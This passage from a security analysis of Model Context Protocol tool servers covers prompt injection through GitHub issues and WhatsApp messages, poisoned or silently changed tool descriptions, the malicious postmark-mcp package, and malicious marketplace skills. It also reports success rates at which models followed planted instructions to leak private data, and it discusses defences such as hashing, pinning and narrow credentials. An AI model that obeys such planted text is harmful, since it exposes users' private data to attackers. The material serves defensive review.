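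This case only partly supports the argument. A missing location check is an ordinary bug, and a careful reviewer could have found it by reading the Git server's code. But the reviewer couldn't have determined from that code how much damage the bug would allow, which depended on what else the user had connected.

### A public issue and a private repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack that did not require a software bug. GitHub is a website that hosts public and private repositories. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs set up a public repository with a simple game and several private ones for personal projects, then connected Claude Desktop to all of them through GitHub's official tool server.

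The attack began with hidden instructions for an agent in an issue on the public repository. The user then asked the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Because the repository was public, anyone could read the pull request, which disclosed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

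Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls. The demonstration used prepared repositories and a model that Anthropic has since replaced with more resistant ones, so it proves that the attack was possible but is weak evidence of how often it would work today.

GitHub's server worked as intended throughout, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't fix the problem by changing the server's code. As Willison points out, this one server supplied the whole trifecta because it could read strangers' issues, access private repositories and publish pull requests. A security team that approves "the GitHub integration" as a single item approves all three capabilities. Reviewers therefore need to count capabilities, because they may learn very little from the number of servers.

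In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir objected that the user had given the agent too much access. The objection is right in this case, because GitHub can issue a credential that covers only one repository, and with that credential the agent would have had no private data to leak. A narrower credential is the first thing a reviewer should ask for, but it doesn't help when a task requires both repositories, such as checking whether a publicly reported bug also affects private code.

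Invariant Labs also recommends limited access but considers fixed credentials too rigid. It proposes a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped this leak while still letting the agent use different repositories in different sessions. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules. Its proposal also blocks the task that needs both repositories, unless someone makes an exception.

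### Risky capabilities in public tool servers

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers to find out how many could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, the three parts of Willison's trifecta. A language model selected candidates from the tool descriptions, and people checked its choices. The researchers then ran the selected tools to see what they actually did.

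They confirmed at least one of the capabilities in 1,062 tools, or 8.7%. Of these, 1,043 had one capability, 17 had two, and 2 had all three. Someone looking for tools that could carry out an entire theft alone would therefore have flagged only 2 of the 12,230. The totals may be too low, because about 30% of the servers required access tokens that were hard to obtain. The totals also cover tools listed in public directories, and companies may connect a quite different selection.

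Zhao and colleagues next assembled ten combinations, mostly from popular servers, and connected them to the agent in Cursor, a code editor. In each trial, a user made a routine request that led the agent to read planted instructions. Private data leaked in 36 of the 100 trials, and at least once in nine of the ten combinations. The most vulnerable combination was a web-page fetcher, a file reader and an email sender, which leaked data in eight of its ten trials. The product team has asked for a similar combination, with access to accounts instead of files.

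One combination never leaked: a web scraper, a project-planning board and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest that the model was hard to lead from one tool to the next because the tools were so unrelated. If that is right, related tools, which a company has more reason to give to one agent, are also easier to exploit together, though ten combinations are too few to be confident about this.

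How often the attack succeeded depended heavily on the model. Zhao and colleagues tested the combination of fetcher, file reader and email sender with several models, using three wordings of the attack in up to five applications. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in at least 40% of attempts, whatever the wording or application. Because the wordings were fixed, the perfect scores are only weak evidence that a model would resist adaptive attacks.

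The researchers also turned off human approval, so the leak rates are higher than they would be with an attentive user. But they cite Anthropic statistics in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let the agent act without asking for approval.

A company could respond by forbidding risky combinations before an agent starts. Schneider and colleagues tested software that does this on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 security policies. Its stricter setting, which requires every tool to be cleared for the most sensitive data in the set, blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples. Its looser setting blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These percentages would differ for a company with other policies. Both settings reject any combination that handles confidential data and includes a tool that can send data outside the organisation. If the company classed payment records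 as confidential, it would have to shut down the support agent it already runs.

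## Flaws in tool servers and in the connecting protocol

Counting theft paths only works if each tool does exactly what it is supposed to do. A bug can give a tool abilities that no reviewer approved, as the flaws in Anthropic's Git server did. It helps to sort such flaws by who can fix them. A tool server's developer can fix an ordinary bug in it. The maintainers of a software development kit can change an unsafe default, which is behaviour that is dangerous unless every developer who uses the kit takes precautions. If software follows the MCP specification exactly and is still unsafe, the flaw is in the protocol, and only the people who write the specification can fix it.

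### Akamai's review of official servers

In 2026 the security company Akamai presented a review of about 300 official MCP servers. Its researchers built an automated, AI-supported tool to analyse how each server authenticates its clients, what it lets them do and how it sends commands to the database or service behind it. They reported vulnerabilities in three servers, all of which connect agents to databases.

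| Server | Flaw | What an attacker could do | Severity and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | SQL injection | Run any command on the database, after gaining access to a connected client | Akamai gives no score. Apache issued a patch in December 2025 |
| Apache Pinot | No authentication over HTTP, and a weak check on queries | Query any table, if the server is reachable | 10.0 out of 10. The supplier, StarTree, added a login option in October 2025 |
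| Alibaba RDS | No authentication on a search tool | Read table names, database structure and similar details | Akamai gives no score. Alibaba declined to fix it |

The Doris server had more protection than many. It verified each user's token, assigned a clearance level and validated queries before running them. But it did not validate the parameter for the database name. The server put that text in front of the query, and the validator checked only the first part of the combined string. A reviewer who confirmed that the server validated queries could easily have missed this flaw. The Pinot server had a much weaker check, which confirmed only that a query began with the word SELECT. According to Akamai, the new login option makes the Pinot server's injection flaw less severe, but the flaw is still in the code.

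Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. It doesn't report how many of the other servers had flaws, so a company can't use its review to estimate how likely a given server is to be vulnerable. The findings are good evidence that an official server may have had no serious security review.

### Bugs in 118 of 273 servers

In *ToFu*, a study from October 2026, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues started with 13,875 records in a public collection of MCP servers. They kept unarchived code repositories with at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and removed duplicates and MCP clients. Of the repositories written in Python or JavaScript, 1,404 offered at least one tool. Most of those would not install or run without an account or an outside service, which left 273 servers to test.

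The researchers used fuzzing, running programs on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but a file tool can read a file outside its permitted folder without crashing. *ToFu* therefore uses the descriptions that tools supply to the model. GPT-4.1 reads each description and selects the relevant checks from a set of 74, so an argument holding a file path gets different tests from one holding a web address. Ordinary code then runs the checks, and on Python servers it can also record which files, addresses and commands the tool uses. The researchers tested each tool for 60 seconds and also ran 24-hour tests on 34 servers.

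This produced 508 candidate bugs. The researchers reproduced them and read the code to learn each server's purpose, so that they would not count intended behavior, such as a script runner running scripts, as a bug. They rejected 103 candidates and merged 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs affected 343 tools in 118 servers, 43% of the servers tested.

| Flaw | Bugs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
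| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns hostile text unaltered, and an application that displays it as a web page may run it as code |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool opens files outside its permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | An attacker can forge entries in the server's log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The tool contacts addresses that should be off limits, such as those inside a private network |
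| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends out data that it should keep |
| Command injection | 3 | The machine runs a command that arrived as an argument |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool leaves a file on the disk |

More than two thirds of the bugs are reflected output or log injection, and their harm depends on what later displays the text or reads the log. So the 43% is not the share of servers that an attacker could take over. There were 64 cases of path traversal, which is usually more serious.

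The sample also leaves out many servers that a support desk would want. A server for email or customer accounts usually needs a login, and the researchers could not run most tools that needed one. Of the servers that other scanners flagged but *ToFu* did not, about 63% failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before their main code ran. On a server for Google Workspace, CodeQL, a widely used code scanner, raised 59 alerts, while *ToFu* raised none because only one tool worked without a Google account. A clean result from a scanner therefore means little unless the reviewer knows how many of the tools it managed to run.

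Testing can also endanger the tester's machine. During the fuzzing, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions that did not belong to it. Ananto and colleagues had run each fuzzer in a sandbox, which enforced limits on what it could reach, partly because of this risk. Testing tools can also have bugs. The NSA describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, that let attackers run code remotely by sending the program crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, so anyone using an older version should update before testing.

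### Why the model's arguments make old bugs worse

Command injection resembles SQL injection, except that the attacker's text runs as an operating system command instead of a database query. Programmers have known how to avoid it for decades. Only three of the 253 bugs were command injections, but they matter more in an agent than they would in an internal program that only staff could use.

The main reason is that the model writes the arguments after reading text from strangers. Suppose the company's account-lookup server accepts connections only from the support agent. Its developer might reasonably trust the agent and skip some checks. But anyone who opens a ticket can try to influence the account number the model sends, so an outsider can reach the bug without connecting to the server.

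The attacker may also be able to choose the argument exactly. Ananto and colleagues wrote text in the format of a tool call and asked the model to repeat it. The agent's software then treated the repeated text as a genuine call. They reproduced this in six frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and CrewAI. Checking the format of calls does not help, because the forged calls are correctly formatted.

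A bug like this also undermines the conclusion reviewers draw from reading the code, that the agent can do only what its tools allow. With command injection in the lookup tool, an attacker could do anything that the server's credentials and the machine allow. A read-only credential would still prevent the attacker from using it to change the accounts, which is a good reason to insist on one even for a tool that only runs lookups.

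Unlike prompt injection, these bugs have a reliable fix, because the server can check every argument and keep values separate from commands. The NSA also recommends checking arguments against the context in which the server will use them. In the account lookup, for example, the server should reject a valid account number if it belongs to anyone other than the customer who opened the ticket.

Validation can't do much with tools that are designed to run code. When another scanner's agent got an AppleScript tool to read a system file, the scanner counted this as an exploit. Ananto and colleagues did not, because the tool is meant to run scripts. A company that needs such a tool has to limit what the scripts can access.

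### The dispute over starting local servers

An MCP host can start a tool server on its own machine and exchange messages with it over the server's standard input and output (stdio). The development kit starts the server by running a command from the host's configuration.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called it a critical flaw that the official kits run any command they receive. If the command doesn't start a tool server, the kit returns an error, but only after running the command. OX Security counts more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and list vulnerabilities in ten products, three of which had patches at the time. They also submitted a malicious test entry to 11 registries, the directories from which people install tool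 servers, and nine accepted it.

An installation is at risk only if someone untrusted can influence its start-up command, so the largest numbers are the least informative. The live platforms and named products are much better evidence.

Anthropic rejected the report, saying that the behaviour "requires explicit user permission" because the user can approve or deny the change to the configuration file (quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*). According to OX Security, Anthropic also considers the behaviour a secure default and expects developers to sanitise their inputs. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio.

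The protocol's history helps explain this position. The Agentic AI Foundation, to which Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in December 2025, explains that MCP was originally designed for one AI application communicating with a server process on the same machine. In that setup, the person who chooses the command usually owns the computer and could run it anyway. According to MCP's security policy, the server can likewise already run code on the machine because someone started it. Even so, the security firm Cantina notes that the project's own guidance treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk that calls for consent, transparency and sandboxing.

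Anthropic's reply fails for services that run on someone else's machine. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, let people submit start-up commands through its web interface without logging in, and OX Security found more than 915 copies on the public internet. An attacker could therefore act as the "user" who gives permission and harm whoever runs the server. But LangFlow's developers could have prevented this by refusing start-up commands from the web.

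In Windsurf, a code editor, the agent could edit the configuration file. Instructions from a hostile website made it add an entry, and the editor ran the new command without asking the user for the permission that Anthropic relies on. OX Security tested the attack on other coding tools and says that Windsurf was the only one that required no user interaction. This suggests that an approval step can work, and that each application's maker decides whether to include one.

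OX Security asked Anthropic to let developers define a fixed list of permitted commands, or to require an explicit setting that marks a program as accepting arbitrary commands. The list works only if it specifies whole commands, including their options. Flowise, another agent-building platform, had permitted only certain programs and stripped out special characters, but the researchers got around this by using an option of a permitted program. An application's developer knows which complete commands the application needs, but the maintainers of a general-purpose kit can't know that. The explicit setting would make the danger visible to developers and give reviewers something to search for in the code, though it would not block an attack by itself.

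Application developers are therefore best placed to prevent the harm, as Anthropic says. But thousands of them use the same few kits, and some will always miss a risk if the kit includes no warning about it, so OX Security is right that the default should change. Neither of its proposals would do much about the nine registries, where the problem is trust in suppliers, because a person who installs a hostile server starts it with an ordinary command. For the support agent, the company's engineers should set the start-up commands when they deploy it, and neither a web form nor the agent should be able to change them.

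### An experiment on the protocol itself

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tried to measure whether MCP makes attacks easier. They ran 847 attack scenarios, most of them adapted from existing benchmarks, on five tool servers and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they used the same attack texts with equivalent tools connected to the agent by direct function calls.

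| Attack | Direct calls | Through MCP | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in data that a server retrieves | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Instructions in a tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| One server's text triggers actions on another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Abuse of sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | Not applicable |

The sampling feature lets a tool server send the host's model a request to generate text. A hostile server can put its own instructions in the request as though the user had typed them. None of the three host applications that Maloyan and Namiot examined showed users where the request came from.

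The researchers summarise the results as a rise of "23–41%", which leaves out the smallest increase and gives percentage points as percentages. They attribute the largest rise to the lack of isolation between MCP servers. But an agent that calls its tools directly normally puts all their results into one context window too, so it's unclear why using MCP should triple the success rate. I think the experiment is reasonable evidence that sampling was dangerous and weak evidence that MCP doubles an agent's overall risk. It also used the first version of the specification, and newer models resist injection far better.

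Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension in which servers prove their identity and permissions with signed certificates, and users must authorise data flows between servers. They report that it cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%, and the rate for attacks across servers to 8.7%. The last figure is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which asking the user left the rate at 31.7% and only a complete ban on flows between servers lowered it to 8.7%. A company that only asks users for approval should therefore not expect the security of a ban. The ban also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 94.2% to 61.8%.

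### What the July 2026 revision changes

In a May 2026 document, the NSA concluded that MCP's security depends more on implementers' discipline than on guarantees in the protocol. Its criticisms apply to the November 2025 specification. The maintainers released a new version on 28 July 2026, and readers can check each criticism against the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| The NSA's criticism | What the July revision does | What implementers still have to do |
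|---|---|---|
| Servers can make requests of clients, reversing the usual pattern | Largely answers it. A server now asks for further input in its reply to a client's request, and sampling is on its way out | Decide what a server may ask for |
| Access control is optional, and nothing ties a session to an identity | Partly answers it. Sessions no longer exist, and some login rules are stricter | Require a login, and define what each user may do |
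| Attackers can hijack sessions or replay messages | Removes session IDs, but adds no general protection against replay | Protect the identifiers that replace sessions, and detect duplicates |
| Messages lack strict validation | Does not answer it. Suppliers can describe inputs in more detail, but structured results may now take any JSON form | Check both inputs and results |
| A trusted server can change without fresh approval | Does not answer it. Clients can sign up for notices that the tool list has changed | Ask for approval again after a change |
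| Servers often lack isolation between tasks | Does not answer it | Keep sensitive tasks and their data apart |
| Implementations behave inconsistently | Clarifies some message formats, but can't make models interpret a request the same way | Test the whole agent |
| Audit logs are poor or missing | Partly answers it. There is a standard way to trace a request between systems | Decide what to record, and keep it |
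| Attackers can exhaust a server's resources | Helps slightly, with caching and limits on complex input descriptions | Limit calls and running time |

Even the criticisms that have been addressed will remain relevant for a while. Sampling is deprecated, so new software should not adopt it, but it will keep working for at least twelve months. According to GitHub (2026), the main development kits remain compatible with older versions. A reviewer should find out which protocol version the host and server actually use, because a recent kit doesn't guarantee the recent behaviour.

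Servers could previously remember a client through its session. Model Context Protocol has removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something must now issue a handle, a piece of text that the model passes back as an argument in later calls. Handles are the protocol's preferred approach because the model can see them and carry them from one tool to another. But anything in the context window can leak. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that someone who reads or inserts a handle through prompt injection could use it as a credential.

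How serious this is depends on what the server checks. Suppose the account-lookup server issues a handle for an open customer record, and a hostile ticket makes the support agent include it in an email. If the server gives the record to anyone who presents the handle, the attacker needs only a way to reach the server. If it also checks that the handle belongs to the person or system making the request, the attacker can't use the stolen handle. In a separate analysis, Akamai similarly advises that servers should not use predictable identifiers or trust the saved state that a client sends back.

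Duplicate requests also need more care than before. If a connection breaks while a server is replying, the July specification requires the client to send the request again with a new ID, even though the server may already have completed the first one. Repeating an account lookup is harmless, but an email tool could send the same reply twice, and a refund tool could pay twice. Because the request ID changes, the server needs another way to recognise the duplicate, such as a refund reference that stays the same when the client tries again.

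The revision does not appear to make authentication compulsory. Its changelog tightens the rules for software that uses authorisation but lists no new requirement that every server use it. This is consistent with Kale, who wrote in September that MCP requires no authentication by default and cited an April scan that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet. SiliconANGLE, however, reports a move to "mandatory OAuth 2.1", a standard for granting access. A reviewer can check whether a particular server requires authentication by calling it without a credential and seeing whether it refuses.

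## Third-party tools that are malicious or change after approval

A tool server without bugs can still do harm if its supplier is dishonest or sells it to someone who is. The support agent's three tools belong to the company, but suppose the product team installs a web-page fetcher that a stranger has published instead of writing its own.

The stranger would then be writing the tool's description, which the model reads on every run, even if the agent never calls the tool. To a programmer, the description is documentation. In many Python servers, it is the comment under a function's name, which normally doesn't affect what the program does. But the model decides what to do partly based on the description, so Microsoft (2026) advises companies to treat tool descriptions as system prompts, the standing instructions that an agent's owner gives it.

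Even an honest supplier can influence the agent through a tool's description. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language.

### Poisoned descriptions, colliding names and late changes

In tool poisoning, a supplier hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrates this on Cursor with a tool that supposedly adds two numbers. The tool's description instructed the agent to read private files, including a login key, and send their contents in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the whole argument.

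A poisoned description can also change how the agent uses another provider's tool, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. In a second experiment, the agent had a trusted email tool as well as the hostile adding tool. The adding tool's description claimed that all email had to go through a certain address. The agent sent its emails to that address, although the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the adding tool to run.

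A poisoned fetcher could therefore redirect the support agent's emails even though it cannot send email itself. If an outside supplier provides the fetcher, its description becomes a third source of untrusted text, after tickets and web pages, which raises the number of theft paths from four to six (3 × 1 × 2).

A name collision occurs when two tools have the same or similar names and the wrong one is called or installed. Attackers can exploit this without hidden instructions. The NSA describes agent software that automatically looks up tool names in public registries as well as in local code, so attackers could get their own code loaded by publishing it under a matching name. A host can prevent collisions between its own tools by adding the server's name to each tool's name and rejecting duplicates, but this doesn't stop an engineer from installing a lookalike package by mistake.

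A supplier can also change a tool after the customer has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. A reviewer who reads the full description at approval has a good chance of spotting malicious text that is already there, but cannot catch text the supplier adds later.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that combines shadowing with a change after approval. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool server and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. Their server's description was harmless when the user first launched and approved it. From the second launch, the server supplied a different description that instructed the agent to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's earlier chats.

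The next time the user sent a message, the agent leaked the chat history through WhatsApp itself. The user got no notice that the description had changed. Cursor asked for confirmation before sending, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a message saying "Hi". The user would have had to scroll right to see the stolen text. A sandbox around the hostile server would not have helped, because the server only supplied text.

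Invariant Labs doesn't report how often the attack worked, and both the agents and the models have changed since April 2025. In June 2026, Microsoft described a similar attack in a scenario about a finance team. A developer changes the description of an approved invoice-checking tool, and the agent starts attaching a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to its calls. Microsoft says attackers used such techniques in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, but doesn't name any victims or give numbers.

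### How often models obey a poisoned description

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured one kind of tool poisoning on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker supplies a tool that records whatever the agent sends it, and a description that directs the agent to call this tool after finishing the user's task. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent called the tool between its last legitimate call and its reply to the user.

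The researchers ran 555 tasks on five tool servers, including those for GitHub and PayPal. Of the 20 combinations of model and server, 18 worked well enough to test. Across those 18, the attack succeeded in 62.64% to 100% of runs. In 16 of them, the share of tasks the agent completed changed by at most 6.63 percentage points, so a company that only checks whether its agent still completes its tasks would probably not notice the leak.

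These rates are surprisingly high for GPT-5, which resisted every attempt when Zhao and colleagues planted instructions in tool results. Only two combinations dropped out, so GPT-5 must account for at least three of the 18, each with a success rate of 62.64% or more. The two studies differ in several ways, and a request to save a log may look more innocent than a request to steal a file. Models may also treat instructions in tool descriptions as more authoritative than those in tool results. Invariant Labs suspected this after finding it slightly harder to attack the WhatsApp agent through an incoming message than through a tool description.

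The test assumes a host that lets the agent call the logging tool without separate approval, so the rates don't apply to a company that requires it. Newer models may also do better. I still think the study is a good reason not to rely on the model to ignore a bad description.

Filters did not solve the problem either. On the GitHub server with GPT-4o, the attack still succeeded more than 55% of the time against each of three defences. A detector that looks for instructions flagged 85.53% of harmless descriptions, which often contain instructions such as "use this tool when the customer asks about delivery". Microsoft recommends using its own product to scan descriptions for imperative language. A company that does so should first run the scanner on tools it already trusts to see how many false alarms it raises.

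### An email tool that copied every message

The best-known malicious tool server, postmark-mcp, stole emails through its code and had no poisoned description. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, kept the code for an official tool server on GitHub. A developer with no connection to Postmark copied that code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

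Koi, a security company, discovered the change when its monitoring software flagged the new version's behaviour. According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version two days later. These dates do not fit well with Koi's account, which describes a tool that worked properly for 15 versions and became part of developers' daily routine, and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. A rule against installing packages less than a month old would have been enough to avoid the malicious version.

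The attack's reach is also uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day to the attacker, but it guessed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and counted each as a separate organisation. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. The number of victims could be much lower than 300.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not protect people who had already installed it. Postmark said it had never published its server on npm before the incident. Anyone who had looked for the package in Postmark's documentation would therefore have found that it was not official.

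An email tool like this would have been disastrous for the support agent. Neither a better model nor a person approving each email would have prevented it, because the model called the right tool with the right recipient and the tool's code added the extra recipient afterwards.

### Malicious skills in an agent marketplace

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines, has a public marketplace for skills called ClawHub. In early 2026, publishing there required one file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Attackers gave their skills names similar to popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings so that they appeared above the originals, which means these figures are of little use to a reviewer.

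On 1 February, Koi disclosed that it had audited 2,857 skills and found 341 (12%) to be malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these listed a required program that was actually Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Macs. By 16 February, Koi (2026) had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or under 8%.

Other counts differ widely. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites an analysis that attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 malicious skills, because people checked each one and did not have time to check all those the scanner flagged. It also counted copies republished under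 new names or accounts as separate skills. These figures don't show how many distinct attacks there were, though twelve accounts suggest rather few attackers.

Most of these attacks resemble those found in malicious software packages. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite. The new risk is that the agent may install the prerequisite itself, with nobody watching. A few skills attacked the agent more directly by rewriting its description of its identity and goals.

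ClawHub is not the only place with weak checks, as OX Security's test of tool-server registries showed.

### Recording a hash at approval

A company can detect a changed tool description by comparing its cryptographic hash with the hash of the version it approved. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different text with the same hash. Invariant Labs recommends hashing tool descriptions to detect changes.

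1. At approval, a reviewer reads the complete text that the server sends to the model, not the summary that the application shows to users.
2. The host writes the tool's name, description and input schema (the definition of the arguments it accepts) in a fixed format, so that a harmless change in the order of the fields makes no difference. It computes a hash of the result.
3. The company stores the hash with the server's identity, somewhere that neither the agent nor the supplier can write to.
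4. Whenever the host receives a list of tools, it computes the hashes again before the model sees any of the text.
5. If a hash differs, or a tool has no stored hash, the host leaves the tool out and sends a reviewer the old and new versions to compare.

The schema matters because it also contains text that the model reads. Hu and colleagues tried planting instructions in parameter names and default values as well as in descriptions. The hash should also cover any other text the server supplies to the model, such as general instructions for using its tools.

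The timing in step 4 matters just as much. Invariant Labs suggests verifying the description before executing the tool, but that check would come too late in its own WhatsApp attack, where the agent never had to execute the hostile tool.

| What happens | Does the hash change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The WhatsApp attacker's server switches descriptions | Yes | The host removes the tool before the model reads the new text |
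| A supplier adds an argument for "supporting details" | Yes | A reviewer can ask what the details are for |
| A supplier corrects a spelling mistake | Yes | The tool stops working until somebody approves the correction |
| The description was already poisoned at approval | No | The host protects the poisoned version |
| A new version of an email tool copies every message | No | The attack succeeds |
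| A remote server starts keeping the data it receives | No | The company sees no difference |
| A web page contains instructions to the agent | No | The model may follow them |

If even a spelling correction to a tool's description requires review, and suppliers revise their descriptions often, reviewers will start approving changes without reading them. As a compromise, the host can keep giving the model the approved description while the new one waits for review. This is reasonable for a tool that only reads public data. I would stop a tool that sends email or moves money during the review, because the supplier may have changed its behaviour at the same time as its description.

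Remote servers are the most serious gap because the supplier can replace the code at any time without changing the description. The fetcher's supplier could start recording every address the agent requests, or return altered pages to only one customer. The NSA advises companies to run servers locally when possible, and always to prefer a local server for private data. A supplier can also show different descriptions to different customers, so the host has to hash the description it receives and can't rely on someone else's scan.

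Hashing tool results can't show whether they are safe, because legitimate results also vary. In Invariant Labs' second WhatsApp experiment, which involved no hostile server, a stranger sent the user a message, the trusted WhatsApp server returned it as it should, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. The NSA recommends treating every output as untrusted, even from components that have passed a review.

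### Pinning, signing, registries and bills of materials

A tool server that runs on a company's own machines is an installed package, so the controls software teams already have for packages apply to it. Each control catches different problems, as the postmark-mcp case shows.

| Control | What it detects or prevents | What it misses | Effect on postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning: install only one exact version | Automatic updates to a version nobody has reviewed | A pinned version that is already malicious | Keeps existing users on a harmless version |
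| Package signing: the publisher attaches a signature that others can verify | Files that somebody altered after signing, or that come from a different publisher | A dishonest publisher, or a stolen signing key | None, if the developer signs the malicious version |
| Private registry: install only from the company's own collection | Lookalike names and packages that nobody approved | Anything that reviewers approve by mistake | Blocks it, unless a reviewer lets it in |
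| Software bill of materials: a list of the components in a program, with versions | Nothing by itself, but shows where a known bad version is running | Anything that nobody has reported yet | Helps to find affected machines after a warning |

Pinning takes little effort and would have protected people who already had the package more than any other measure. It works best with a hash of the package file, so that nobody can substitute a different file under the same version number. But pinning also blocks security fixes. A company that had pinned an old version of Anthropic's Git server would have kept all three of the server's flaws, so someone has to watch for security notices and update the pin.

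A valid signature on a package establishes who published it, which is useful only if the company has a reason to trust that publisher. In this case, checking signatures would have helped a customer who insisted on Postmark's own. The NSA recommends a different kind of signing for MCP, which detects tampering with messages between client and server. A hostile server can still sign its own messages.

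With a private registry, someone has to decide whether to allow a tool before the company uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of outside components and a regularly checked list of permitted tools and versions. The decision to allow a tool still has to be a good one. In Microsoft's scenario, the manager responsible for the service had approved the invoice tool, but nobody had done a separate security review.

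A bill of materials helps only after someone else has found the problem. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public record that identifies postmark-mcp as malicious, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the harmful version came out. A company with a good inventory could then have found its affected machines within minutes, removed the package and replaced any passwords that had passed through email. Koi complains that tool servers are often missing from inventories.

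None of the four controls does much about a remote server, because the company never installs its code. The company should probably write its own version of a tool as simple as a web-page fetcher. Then no outside supplier controls the tool's description or code, and the company only has to pin and track the outside libraries it uses.

### When only the model changes

Even when every hash matches and every package is at its approved version, the company's support agent might start looking up accounts for tickets it used to answer without a lookup, possibly because the model has changed. If the host requests a model by a general name, the model's developer can point that name to a newer version without any change on the company's side.

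Switching an agent to a new model can make an approved tool dangerous, even if the tool hasn't changed. Its description might contain an odd sentence that the previous model ignored in every test but the new one follows. The new model might also combine tools differently, or include more detail in the emails it sends. If a reviewer approved the tools after watching the agent use them, that approval covers only their behaviour with the model the agent was using then.

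The change will often be an improvement, because newer models tend to resist injection better. But a model that improves on average can still get worse at something, as Anthropic's mixed results for Opus 5.5 illustrate.

The company should therefore request a specific, dated version of the model if the developer offers one, and record it alongside the tool hashes. The record should also include the company's standing instructions and the version of the host, since changing either can also alter the agent's behaviour. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can hash the model's files, but with a hosted model it has to trust the developer's assurance that the version has not changed.

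Before switching models, the company can give the old and new ones the same tickets and compare their tool calls. Comparing only the final replies is not enough, because the agents that Hu and colleagues attacked mostly finished their tasks as usual. If the new model calls an extra tool, or passes more data to the same one, a reviewer should find out why. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating how agents behave when their model or tools change, and keeping a way to return to a version known to behave well. With a hosted model, the company can return to the old version only until the developer withdraws it.

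## Identity, permissions and delegated authority

Even if the model and every tool match their approved versions, a ticket can still mislead the support agent. The damage depends largely on which credentials the company has given the agent and whether the company's systems can identify on whose behalf the agent is using them, a problem much older than language models.

### A compiler that overwrote the bills

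The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the accident, which happened about eleven years earlier. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the records.

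The code that wrote the debugging output originally had no bug. Hardy argues that it became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

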